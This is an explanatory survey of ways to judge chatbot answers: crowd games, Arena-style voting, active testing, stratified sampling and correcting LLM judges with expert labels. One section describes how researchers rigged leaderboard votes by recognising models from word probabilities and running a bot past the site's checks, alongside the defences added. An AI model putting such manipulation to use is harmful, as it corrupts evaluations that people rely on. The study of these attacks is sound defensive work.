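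There is much less evidence for text. MIT News lists research papers and anonymised doctor-patient conversations among the material that Centaur's players label, but gives no accuracy figures for either. Judging text also differs from labelling ultrasound clips. A clip lasts six seconds and has three possible labels, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and checking one of them may require knowledge that players can't gain by practising on other answers.

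*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a game-like contest to judge chatbots. Twenty students each talked to several chatbots at once, without knowing which was which. After every turn they chose the best reply, which earned its chatbot a point and became part of the conversation that all the chatbots saw. The resulting rankings of five English chatbots and five Chinese ones exactly matched rankings based on detailed scores from other raters. The study shows that quick choices can replace slow scoring when ranking a few chatbots, although it compared the results with other raters' scores, not with expert labels. The students had no score of their own, so the study did not test whether competition makes raters more accurate.

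A text game with prizes would also tempt players to ask a chatbot for the answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tested several ways of scoring raters without reference labels, including an expectation–maximisation algorithm like Dawid and Skene's. These methods separated good raters from bad ones well when few raters copied from a language model, but much less well as the share of copiers rose towards 20%. The paper proposes scoring raters on how far they agree with each other beyond what the language model's answers would explain.

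### Gamified adversarial prompting

In *gamified adversarial prompting* (GAP), players look for questions that a model answers wrongly. This comes closer to judging chatbots, because players mark written answers, although the answers are about images. In *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024) report running GAP on the messaging app Telegram to collect training data for a small model. They offered cash prizes of $150 and the prospect of cryptocurrency, and attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks.

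A session has ten images, with up to two minutes for each. The player asks a question about the image and marks the model's answer as correct or wrong. The player can ask another question after marking an answer correct, but moves to the next image after marking one wrong.

Five of the ten images are "tainted". These are simple pictures with no more than two objects, and the model had already described them completely and without error. The game sometimes secretly instructs the model to change its answer about a tainted image slightly, so the organisers know which of these answers are false. A player who marks such an answer wrong earns 20 points. The other five images are more complex and yield the useful questions, but they earn no points because nobody knows beforehand whether the model's answers about them are right. Players do not know which images are tainted.

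The organisers then have to decide whether to believe a player who marks an answer wrong on a complex image. They use the player's record on the tainted images:

trust = c × s / (c × s + f × (1 − s))

Here s is the share of answers that are false, c is the share of false answers that the player catches, and f is the share of correct answers that the player marks "wrong". Suppose half of the answers on tainted images are false, and a player catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the correct ones "wrong". Trust is then 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.89. Yadav and colleagues accepted a player's "wrong" marks when trust was above 0.8, so this player would pass. A player who marked every answer "wrong" would have a trust of 0.5 and fail.

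The formula assumes that trust carries over from the tainted images to the complex ones, but it does not if the share of false answers differs between them. If the model gives false answers only 10% of the time on the complex images, the same player's trust is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47, and most of the accepted marks are false alarms. For this player's trust to reach 0.8, at least a third of the answers would have to be false. Such a share may have been realistic for a small model in 2024 facing people trying to trick it, but it is less likely for a stronger model answering ordinary questions.

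The organisers could instead carry over only the player's two rates, c and f, and estimate the share of false answers from the marks themselves. If this player marks 17% of answers on complex images as wrong, the share of false answers is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. This estimate still assumes that players notice errors as readily in a crowded street scene as in a picture of a single object. An expert could check more directly by reviewing a random sample of the "wrong" marks.

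Players might also learn to recognise the simple images and answer carelessly on the rest, which earn them nothing. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report no sign of it in manual checks of the data. They also reduced the difference between the two sets over time by retraining the model on complex images and then moving those images into the tainted set. DiagnosUs is less exposed to this risk because its training and test clips were random samples from the same hospital's records.

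Training on the questions roughly tripled the model's score on similar questions, from 0.147 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the players judged well, because trained staff wrote the correct answers, and a few questions that the model had already answered correctly do little harm in training. Such mistakes would matter more to an evaluator estimating the model's error rate, because each correct answer that players marked wrong would raise the estimate.

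### Voting for curiosity and free use

Open voting sites attract raters without offering points or prizes. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the site's main mode, in which a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. According to Arena (2026), the site had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes by June 2026.

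Users take part for free access to leading models and out of curiosity about which one wrote the better answer. The site pays for that access by selling evaluations to AI companies. This does not always work. Yupp, a rival with the same business model and more than 1.3 million users, closed on 31 March 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

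Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and invites them to vote as often as they like. They need no qualifications, and the site asks only which answer they prefer. Voters know what they wanted from their own prompt, while a hired rater can only guess. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Voters' expectations also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on fixed versions of models to argue that the public's standards have risen, so a fall in a model's ratings need not mean that the model has become worse.

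Opinions differ on whether such votes measure accuracy. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that motivated voters implicitly judge factuality and penalise models that invent things. The crowd workers whom Wu and Aji tested preferred correct answers only slightly to ones with major errors, though they had not written the questions themselves. Arena itself seems to consider votes insufficient, since in July 2026 it introduced a ranking that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference (Arena, 2026). It labelled more than two million claims from real conversations, and by default the factuality labels have a weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that several verifiers check each claim, and that Arena chose the weight to penalise inaccurate models without ignoring preferences, since the checking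 can be pedantic.

### What bad votes do

Some visitors vote carelessly, and some may want a particular model to win. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) measured the possible damage using 55,000 published votes on 64 models. The study treated the ranking from these votes as true, then replaced some of the votes and tracked the ranks of three models. When 10% of the votes were random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move.

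Random votes do not favour any model. A model that wins 60% of honest comparisons would win about 59% if a tenth of the votes were random, so with enough votes the order should barely change. The jumps of five places probably occurred because the three models involved had few votes (together they appeared in less than 10% of the sample) and close rivals. Rankings can be fragile even without careless voters. A study described in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* found that removing under 0.3% of ratings could change the leader on most platforms.

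Rigged votes are more serious, because collecting more votes does not reduce their effect if the rigged share stays the same. A model that would win half of its comparisons under honest voting would win 55% if its supporters rigged a tenth of them. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, rigging 10% of votes raised one model from 21st to 17th place, another from 36th to 29th, and a third model by even more places.

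To rig a vote, an attacker must work out which anonymous answer came from the favoured model. Zhao and colleagues did this by checking the probability the model assigned to each word of an answer, and recognised 91% to 100% of its answers. They also wrote a program that submitted 100 prompts and votes to the live site in October 2024 and got past its bot checks. The program voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

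Careless votes are hard to filter out because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues had four committed students rate answers to open-ended questions, with no time limit and separate criteria such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that discarded votes for disagreeing with the majority would therefore discard many careful ones. Assessing all of a user's votes together may work better, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are best.

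### Arena's safeguards

The site has since added several defences. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang et al. identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time, and worked with the site's developers to make attacks more expensive. The site already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and detection of malicious users, and the developers began adding logins and another bot test.

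LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes filters that remove votes after they are cast. One discards about 10% of votes because their prompts are too repetitive. Another discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which make up under 4% of the total. Since September 2025, a third has removed users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, to target people who vote arbitrarily. In January 2026 the site began applying its filters more consistently, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the rankings changed very little.

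The same log shows how the site handles biases it can identify. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had shown two answers instead of one. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The site estimated both effects and removed them from the scores.

AI companies can also distort the ranking without casting a vote. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to please voters. The site said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its own rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that telling companies their models' code names may make manipulation easier. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026),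 still allows companies to test several anonymous versions before a release. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and marks scores from pre-release tests as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes.

These safeguards screen for suspicious behaviour but do not measure whether a voter can tell a good answer from a bad one. Check items are hard to add because visitors write their own prompts, which have no reference labels. The site could sometimes insert an error into one of the two answers, as GAP does, but that would mislead people who had come for help.

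Arena's specialist rankings do not solve this problem either. Since November 2025 it has offered an "Expert" ranking, based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and separate rankings for fields such as medicine and law. People who write such prompts may well know more than the average visitor. But the site selects prompts rather than voters, so a patient's preference between two medical answers can count as much as a physician's.

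## Choosing which outputs the experts see

An evaluator who can get only 200 expert labels for 10,000 chatbot answers has to decide which 200 answers the experts will read. If the chatbot is competent, most answers in a random sample are fine, so an expert such as a physician spends most of the time confirming good ones. Whether to send the expert the doubtful answers instead depends on what the labels are for.

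*Active learning* means choosing items to label so that a model trained on the labels improves fastest, while *active testing* means choosing them to estimate a model's average performance with the least error. Both use a low-compute model to predict which labels would be most informative, but labels chosen for training give a misleading error rate unless the evaluator corrects for the selection.

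Suppose an automated check sorts the 10,000 answers into 9,000 routine ones, of which 5% are wrong, and 1,000 hard ones, of which 50% are wrong. The chatbot's error rate is then (450 + 500) / 10,000 = 9.5%. If the physician labels 200 hard answers, about 100 will be wrong, and an evaluator who took this share as the error rate would report 50%. If the physician instead labels 100 answers from each group, the share would be about 27.5%. Either set would still be good for training a judge.

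### Active learning

The usual method is *uncertainty sampling*. A classifier trained on the labels so far estimates the probability that each unlabelled output is wrong, and the evaluator sends the experts the outputs with probabilities closest to 50%. The evaluator then retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats the process. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0.29 bits when the classifier is 95% sure. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for labelling text, lists two other criteria: disagreement among a committee of models, and density, which favours outputs that resemble many others. It also notes that the classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide at the beginning, when there are few labels (the "cold-start problem").

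Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on near-duplicates, such as 50 versions of one question about paracetamol. *Diversity sampling* avoids this by choosing outputs that are far apart in a numerical representation of their content. Some methods combine the two.

The skewed selection does not necessarily harm training. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that correcting for the resulting bias improved simple models such as linear regression but could make neural networks worse. They suggest that the bias makes a large network less likely to fit its few training examples too closely. An evaluator may therefore want to correct for the bias when estimating an error rate but not when training a judge.

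### Active learning on TikTok comments

Active learning does not always beat random choice. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested it on detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from 278,000 on political parties' accounts, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. The 1,200 comments labelled by at least three workers supplied the reference labels, and the other 3,800, with one label each, were used for training.

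Active learning began with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. Hakimi and colleagues tried two uncertainty strategies and two diversity strategies on four classifiers, with ten random starts each. They repeated the experiment with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from Qwen3.5, an open model. Their main score, macro-F1, is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when a classifier misses hostile comments or wrongly flags others.

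| Training labels | Number | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 across the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, chosen by entropy | 530 | $44 | 0.703–0.714 |
| Crowd, chosen at random | 530 | $44 | 0.677–0.702 |
| Crowd, all training comments | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, all comments not used for testing | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

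No strategy reliably beat random choice, though entropy came closest. With crowd labels, entropy scored 0.002 to 0.026 higher than random choice on all four classifiers, but with GPT-5.2's labels it scored 0.026 lower on one of them. The diversity strategies did worse. Hakimi and colleagues suspect that filtering the comments by topic had already done much of the selection, and warn that the result may not hold for unfiltered material. Active learning is more useful where errors are rare, as with a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in 200.

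The source of the labels mattered more than how the comments were selected. GPT-5.2's labels for the larger set of comments produced better classifiers than the crowd's 3,800 labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. Qwen3.5's labels were about as good as the crowd's. However, each crowd training label came from one worker, and the workers often disagreed, so the study does not show that a model's labels are better than an expert's.

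The models' labels also had faults. GPT-5.2 did well when asked two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. When asked a single question, it labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile instead of 21.8%. Even with two questions, it labelled comments about border control hostile far more often than the crowd did, by 49 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on crowd labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Uncertainty sampling would miss these confident errors, and so would a system that sends only low-confidence items to people for a final label.

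The study also shows how easily selection distorts a rate. Hakimi and colleagues enriched the comments shown to the crowd with ones that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile when asked the single question, aiming for 40% instead of the 30% found among all 25,974 comments. The crowd agreed with 49% of those labels. In the resulting reference set, 21.7% of comments were hostile, which Hakimi and colleagues note is close to the 21.8% that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile. If the reference set had the same mix as the full set, the crowd's rate would have been only about 17%.

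### Correcting for the selection

The standard correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, also known as Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Each labelled output counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

N is the number of outputs, yᵢ is 1 if labelled output i is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and πᵢ is the probability that output i was chosen. With 100 labels from each group, a routine answer has a 1 in 90 chance of being chosen and a hard one has a 1 in 10 chance. If the physician finds 5 wrong routine answers and 50 wrong hard ones, the estimated total is 5 × 90 + 50 × 10 = 950 wrong answers out of 10,000, or 9.5%.

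The correction works only if every output has some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate otherwise counts excluded outputs as free of errors. If the physician reads only hard answers, weighting lowers the estimate from 50% to 5%, and the evaluator cannot tell from the labels that 450 routine answers are wrong. One remedy is to choose a small share of outputs completely at random and the rest by any rule the evaluator prefers.

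In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator fixes how many labels each group gets, samples outputs at random within each group, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all outputs. The variance of the estimate is Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ, where Wₕ is the group's share, pₕ its error rate and nₕ its number of labels. *Neyman allocation* minimises this variance by giving each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). That product is 9,000 × 0.218 = 1,962 for the routine answers and 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 for the hard ones, so out of 200 labels the routine answers get 159 and the hard ones get 41.

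| Choice of 200 labels | Routine | Hard | Variance compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 180 | about 20 | 100% |
| In proportion to group size | 180 | 20 | 79% |
| Neyman allocation | 159 | 41 | 70% |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| Mostly hard answers | 50 | 150 | 183% |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 30%, so about 141 labels would be as precise as 200 random ones. At $50 a label, that saves nearly $3,000. Most labels still go to routine answers, because they make up nine tenths of the total and a small mistake about their error rate has a large effect on the overall estimate. An evaluator who concentrated on hard answers would get a less precise estimate than one who chose at random, even with the right weights.

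Most of the gain comes from sorting the answers into groups, since sampling the groups in their natural proportions already cuts the variance by 21%. Better sorting would help much more. If 1% of the routine answers and 86% of the hard ones were wrong, the overall error rate would still be 9.5%, but Neyman allocation would need only 36 labels to match the precision of 200 labels on randomly chosen answers. Groups are most useful when their answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because such groups need few labels.

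In practice the evaluator does not know the error rates in advance and has to estimate them from a pilot sample or a model.

### Active testing of language models

Active testing applies the same principle to single outputs. A *surrogate* model predicts the correct labels, and the evaluator uses these predictions to set each output's chance of selection. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. An output's chance of selection rose with the surrogate's estimate of the loss of the model under test, so outputs on which the two models' predictions differed were the most likely to be selected.

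To correct for the selection they used an estimator that Farquhar and colleagues had devised, called LURE. It allows for the fact that no output is chosen twice. The label chosen at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the number of outputs, M the number of labels to be bought, and q the output's chance of selection at that step. With 10,000 outputs and 200 labels, an output ten times as likely as average to be chosen at the first step gets a weight of 0.12. One that is a tenth as likely gets 9.8.

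Berrada and colleagues tested the method mainly on Meta's Llama 2 models, using four text-classification tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. For the same number of labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random choice, and reductions of 25–50% were typical. The error is squared, so a 32% reduction has about the same effect as adding 47% more random labels. A small surrogate could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice exam questions, the method still beat random choice in most cases, but not when testing the strongest model.

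These tasks required only a category or a letter as the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE failed to beat random choice on any of four benchmarks when models wrote out their answers. One reason was that the probabilities a model gives to its words reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the facts. But LURE still failed when the researchers measured uncertainty about meaning instead. They attribute this to the weights. The surrogate often had low uncertainty on questions where the tested model was uncertain, and those questions were unlikely to be chosen but had large weights when they were.

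Their alternative avoids separate weights for each question:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers have the same meaning form one group. The rest form four groups of equal size, according to how much the answers vary in meaning (their *semantic entropy*).
3. Each group gets labels in proportion to Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75). Nₕ is the number of questions in the group, and pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
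4. The evaluator labels random questions from each group and weights the groups by size.

The method matched the precision of random choice with 15–28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly chosen ones. In a separate test on general-knowledge questions, the method cut the squared error by 16%. Knowing each group's standard deviation exactly would have cut it by 17%, so further gains would have to come from better groups.

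Liu and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers so that grading mistakes would not obscure the results. An expert's label on a page of medical advice is less reliable, which reduces the gain. If the physician in the worked example mislabelled 5% of answers at random, Neyman allocation would cut the variance by 16% instead of 30%, because the mistakes would make the routine answers less predictable.

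Experts can judge even fewer outputs when many earlier models have answered the same questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses records of earlier models' results to predict whether a new model will answer each question correctly. Its method favours questions with a high √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, and questions that would most improve the predictions. It then corrects the average prediction using the weighted results from the selected questions. For an equally narrow confidence interval, the method needed as little as a fifth of the questions that random selection needed. A company has such records if it reruns a fixed test on every new version of its model, but they do not exist for recent conversations with patients. Evaluators can also combine selection with an LLM judge's predictions,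 which do not require these records.

### Questions that separate models

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best can skip prompts on which the models do equally well. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked prompts by how well they were likely to distinguish between models. Raters declared up to 54% fewer ties on the top fifth of prompts than on random prompts.

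Savings in labels are usually smaller. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used human ratings of translations to test several rules for choosing texts. Choosing the texts that the models translated most differently needed 77% as many ratings as random choice to rank the models equally accurately. Choosing texts on which an automatic metric ranked the models in the same order as it did overall needed 71%. With crude metrics that count matching words or characters, such selection was no better than random choice.

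Zouhar and colleagues advise against simply choosing the hardest texts. If the evaluator picks texts that one model failed on, the test is unfair to that model. Hard texts also tend to take longer to rate. In the worked example, if a hard answer took the physician twice as long as a routine one, the 141 chosen labels would save 23% of the time instead of 30%.

When each question has one correct answer, an expert can write it once and a program can score every model against it. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, use this to find the best of many models. Their method keeps a running probability for each model that it is the best, and sends the expert the question with the lowest value of

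Σⱼ Σₖ P(j) P(k) s(j, k)

where P(j) is the probability that model j is the best and s(j, k) is the similarity of the answers from models j and k. Suppose models A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best and C has 10%. A question on which only C gives a different answer scores 0.82. If A and C agree and B differs, the score is 0.505, so the expert gets that question, which can separate the two leading candidates.

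The method beat its strongest competitor on all 23 datasets, with up to 81.8% fewer expert answers. This reduction applies to choosing a model, not to measuring how good it is. When all the models agree, they may all be wrong, and the method would rarely send those cases to experts.

In *online model selection*, questions arrive one at a time. The method in *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) decides immediately whether to ask an expert for the correct answer to each one. The chance of asking rises when the leading models' answers differ and when it is unclear which model is best. When the expert answers, the method divides each model's loss by the chance of asking, which is inverse-probability weighting again. The model that currently looks best answers the questions that do not go to the expert.

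Across ten datasets, Turrin and colleagues' method identified the best model with up to 71.67% fewer expert answers than the best competing method. To find a model within 0.1% of the best, it needed 71% fewer expert answers on one set of reading questions, 21% fewer on medical calculations and less than 1% fewer on grammar correction. To find one within 2.5% of the best, it needed 20% and 28% more expert answers than its competitors on two datasets. Turrin and colleagues scored each model by how similar its answers were to a reference answer, which is a weak test of advice that can be correctly worded in many ways.

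With pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can also choose which models to compare. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early rule under which the site showed each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If two pairs' results are equally variable, the pair with a quarter as many votes as the other is about eight times as likely to appear. The site then weighted the votes to correct for showing some pairs more often than others.

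*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing both which pairs of models to compare and which prompts to use. A sorting algorithm picks the pairs, and each comparison continues until there is a clear winner. The evidence for each model starts at 1 and is multiplied after every vote, for example by 1.4 for a vote in the model's favour and 0.6 for a vote against it. Voting stops when the evidence for either model reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the worse model below 5%. If people prefer one model 70% of the time, this takes about 36 votes. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 600, even with multipliers suited to a close contest.

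The method uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, chooses those prompts more often, and corrects the evidence for this uneven sampling. It produced accurate rankings with 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. Much of this reduction probably comes from stopping early and skipping unnecessary pairs rather than from choosing prompts. For example, suppose people prefer B 90% of the time on half of the prompts and have no preference on the other half. Even knowing exactly which prompts belong to each half would reduce the 36 votes only to about 31.

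### When the selecting model is confidently wrong

A common objection to these methods is that they no longer reduce the number of expert labels needed when the selecting model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model estimates that 0.1% of the routine answers are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. Neyman allocation would then give 73 labels to the routine answers and 127 to the hard ones, and the variance would be 27% higher than with random choice instead of 30% lower.

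The estimate is still unbiased when the model's predictions are wrong, because the weights depend only on the chances of selection. Wu and colleagues prove this for their method, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a bad predictor cannot raise the chance of declaring the worse model better above the chosen limit. A bad predictor can still waste labels. In the example with 36 votes, the theory of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues guarantees a saving in labels only if the predictor's errors have a standard deviation below about 13 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' confidence intervals are also reliable only with enough labels. A simple interval guaranteed to hold at any sample size would be too wide to be useful even with 1,200 labels.

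Evaluators can also limit how much they trust the selecting model. If a tenth of the choices are random, no output can count for more than ten times its weight in a random sample. The constant 0.75 in Liu and colleagues' formula has a similar effect. With the same false belief about the routine answers, the formula would assign 170 labels to those answers and 30 to the hard ones, and the variance would be 28% lower than with random choice. Almost all the benefit remains because the sorting was still good and only the error-rate estimate was wrong.

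The choice of surrogate, the model that selects the outputs, also matters. Berrada and colleagues found that Gemma 3, a small model from Google, worked particularly well for testing Llama 2 on MMLU, and they suggest that using a surrogate from a different family helps. A stronger surrogate is not always better. On the film reviews, the larger Llama 2 model worked poorly as a surrogate while the smaller one worked well. This happened because some reference labels were wrong. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the suspect reviews solved the problem. An expert's mistake on an output that the surrogate predicted to be easy could cause the same problem, so a second expert should check outputs with very large weights.

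Evaluators can also check the precision of a test while it is running. Berrada and colleagues repeatedly resampled the weighted results to estimate the error, and after about 100 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most tests. But resampling cannot reveal a kind of mistake that the sample doesn't include. If 100 dangerous answers are hidden among the 9,000 routine ones, 159 random labels from that group will miss all of them about 17% of the time. With the 73 labels that the group would get if the model were overconfident, the figure is 44%.

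## Correcting an automated judge with a few expert labels

An LLM judge can label all 10,000 of a chatbot's answers at little cost. If physicians label a random sample of the same answers, comparing their labels with the judge's gives an estimate of the error in the judge's average. Subtracting that error from the judge's average over all 10,000 answers gives an estimate that is right on average, however poor the judge is. This correction applies only to the average and does not identify which of the judge's labels are wrong.

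### Agreement and bias

Suppose physicians and a judge both label the same 400 randomly chosen answers:

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: wrong | 26 | 10 |
| Physicians: correct | 20 | 344 |

The judge agrees with the physicians on 370 answers, or 92.5% (a kappa of 0.59). But it marks 11.5% of answers as wrong, compared with the physicians' 9%, because it marked 20 correct answers as wrong (false alarms) and missed only 10 wrong ones. Agreement depends on the total number of mistakes, while *judge bias*, the gap between the judge's average and the experts', depends on the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. With the same 92.5% agreement, the judge would have reported an error rate of 16.5% if all 30 mistakes had been false alarms and 1.5% if all had been misses. As with a crowd, more labels from the judge would not reduce the bias.

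Bias can also change a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. With 92.5% agreement, a judge could therefore put two models in the wrong order unless their true scores differed by more than 15 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so agreement alone would guarantee their order only if it exceeded 99%.

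A bias that is the same for every model does not harm a ranking. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked models on MMLU exam questions almost perfectly. A bias that grows with the quality of the model can distort the ranking. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80% right, and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets all of those right and another 5%, while model B gets all of them right and another 10%. The judge marks a model down whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%, although B is better. The whole ranking reverses if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models miss some of the questions the judge gets right. When Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, supplied the key for ten leading models, their order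 changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

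High agreement between a judge and people can make a false result look more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated biased judges comparing conditions that did not really differ. On rating scales, the judges' scores showed a "significant" difference most often when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge has little random noise to hide its bias. With right-or-wrong labels, higher kappas reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false differences in about 37% of tests, when the intended rate was 5%.

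### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates the judge's bias on the answers that experts have labelled and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the N other answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the n labelled answers

If the judge marks 12% of the other 9,600 answers as wrong, the corrected rate is 12% + (9% − 11.5%) = 9.5%. The method doesn't require knowing why the judge errs, but the experts must label a random sample. If they label only answers that look suspicious, they will measure the judge's bias on those answers rather than on the whole set.

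The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − expert) / n

The first term is tiny here because the judge has labelled 9,600 answers. The second term is larger because the judge made 30 mistakes on a sample with only 36 wrong answers. The standard error is 1.40 percentage points, compared with 1.43 for the physicians' 400 labels alone, so adding the judge reduced the error only as much as 16 more physician labels would have.

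A tuned version of PPI does better by trusting the judge only in part:

tuned rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

A weight λ of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(judge, expert) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)), which is 0.52 in the example. The tuned rate is then 9% + 0.52 × 0.5%, or about 9.3%. Its variance is

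(Var(expert) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the table above, ρ is 0.6, so the expression in the second brackets is 1 − 0.36 × 0.96 = 0.654. The 400 labels are as precise as 400 / 0.654, or about 611, labels without a judge. This ratio, 1.53, is the *sample efficiency factor*. At $50 a label, the judge has saved about $10,500, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.0% to 11.5% instead of from 6.2% to 11.8%.

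Further labels from the judge would add almost nothing. Even an unlimited number would make the 400 expert labels worth only 625, because the factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', which can be zero even when the judge is unbiased and agreement is high. For example, if a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong and a judge flags 10% of answers at random, the judge will have no bias and 82% agreement with the experts, but its labels will not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

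Correcting the judge's scores can change the conclusion of a comparison. In a synthetic example constructed by Arawjo, a student added style rules to make a chatbot's feedback plainer and shorter. The judge favoured long answers, and on 60 practice sessions it scored the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, effectively a tie. The student then scored 15 randomly chosen items from each version. Agreement with the judge was a reassuring 0.83, but the corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true improvement was 1.5 points, and the student did not need to know about the judge's length bias to make the correction.

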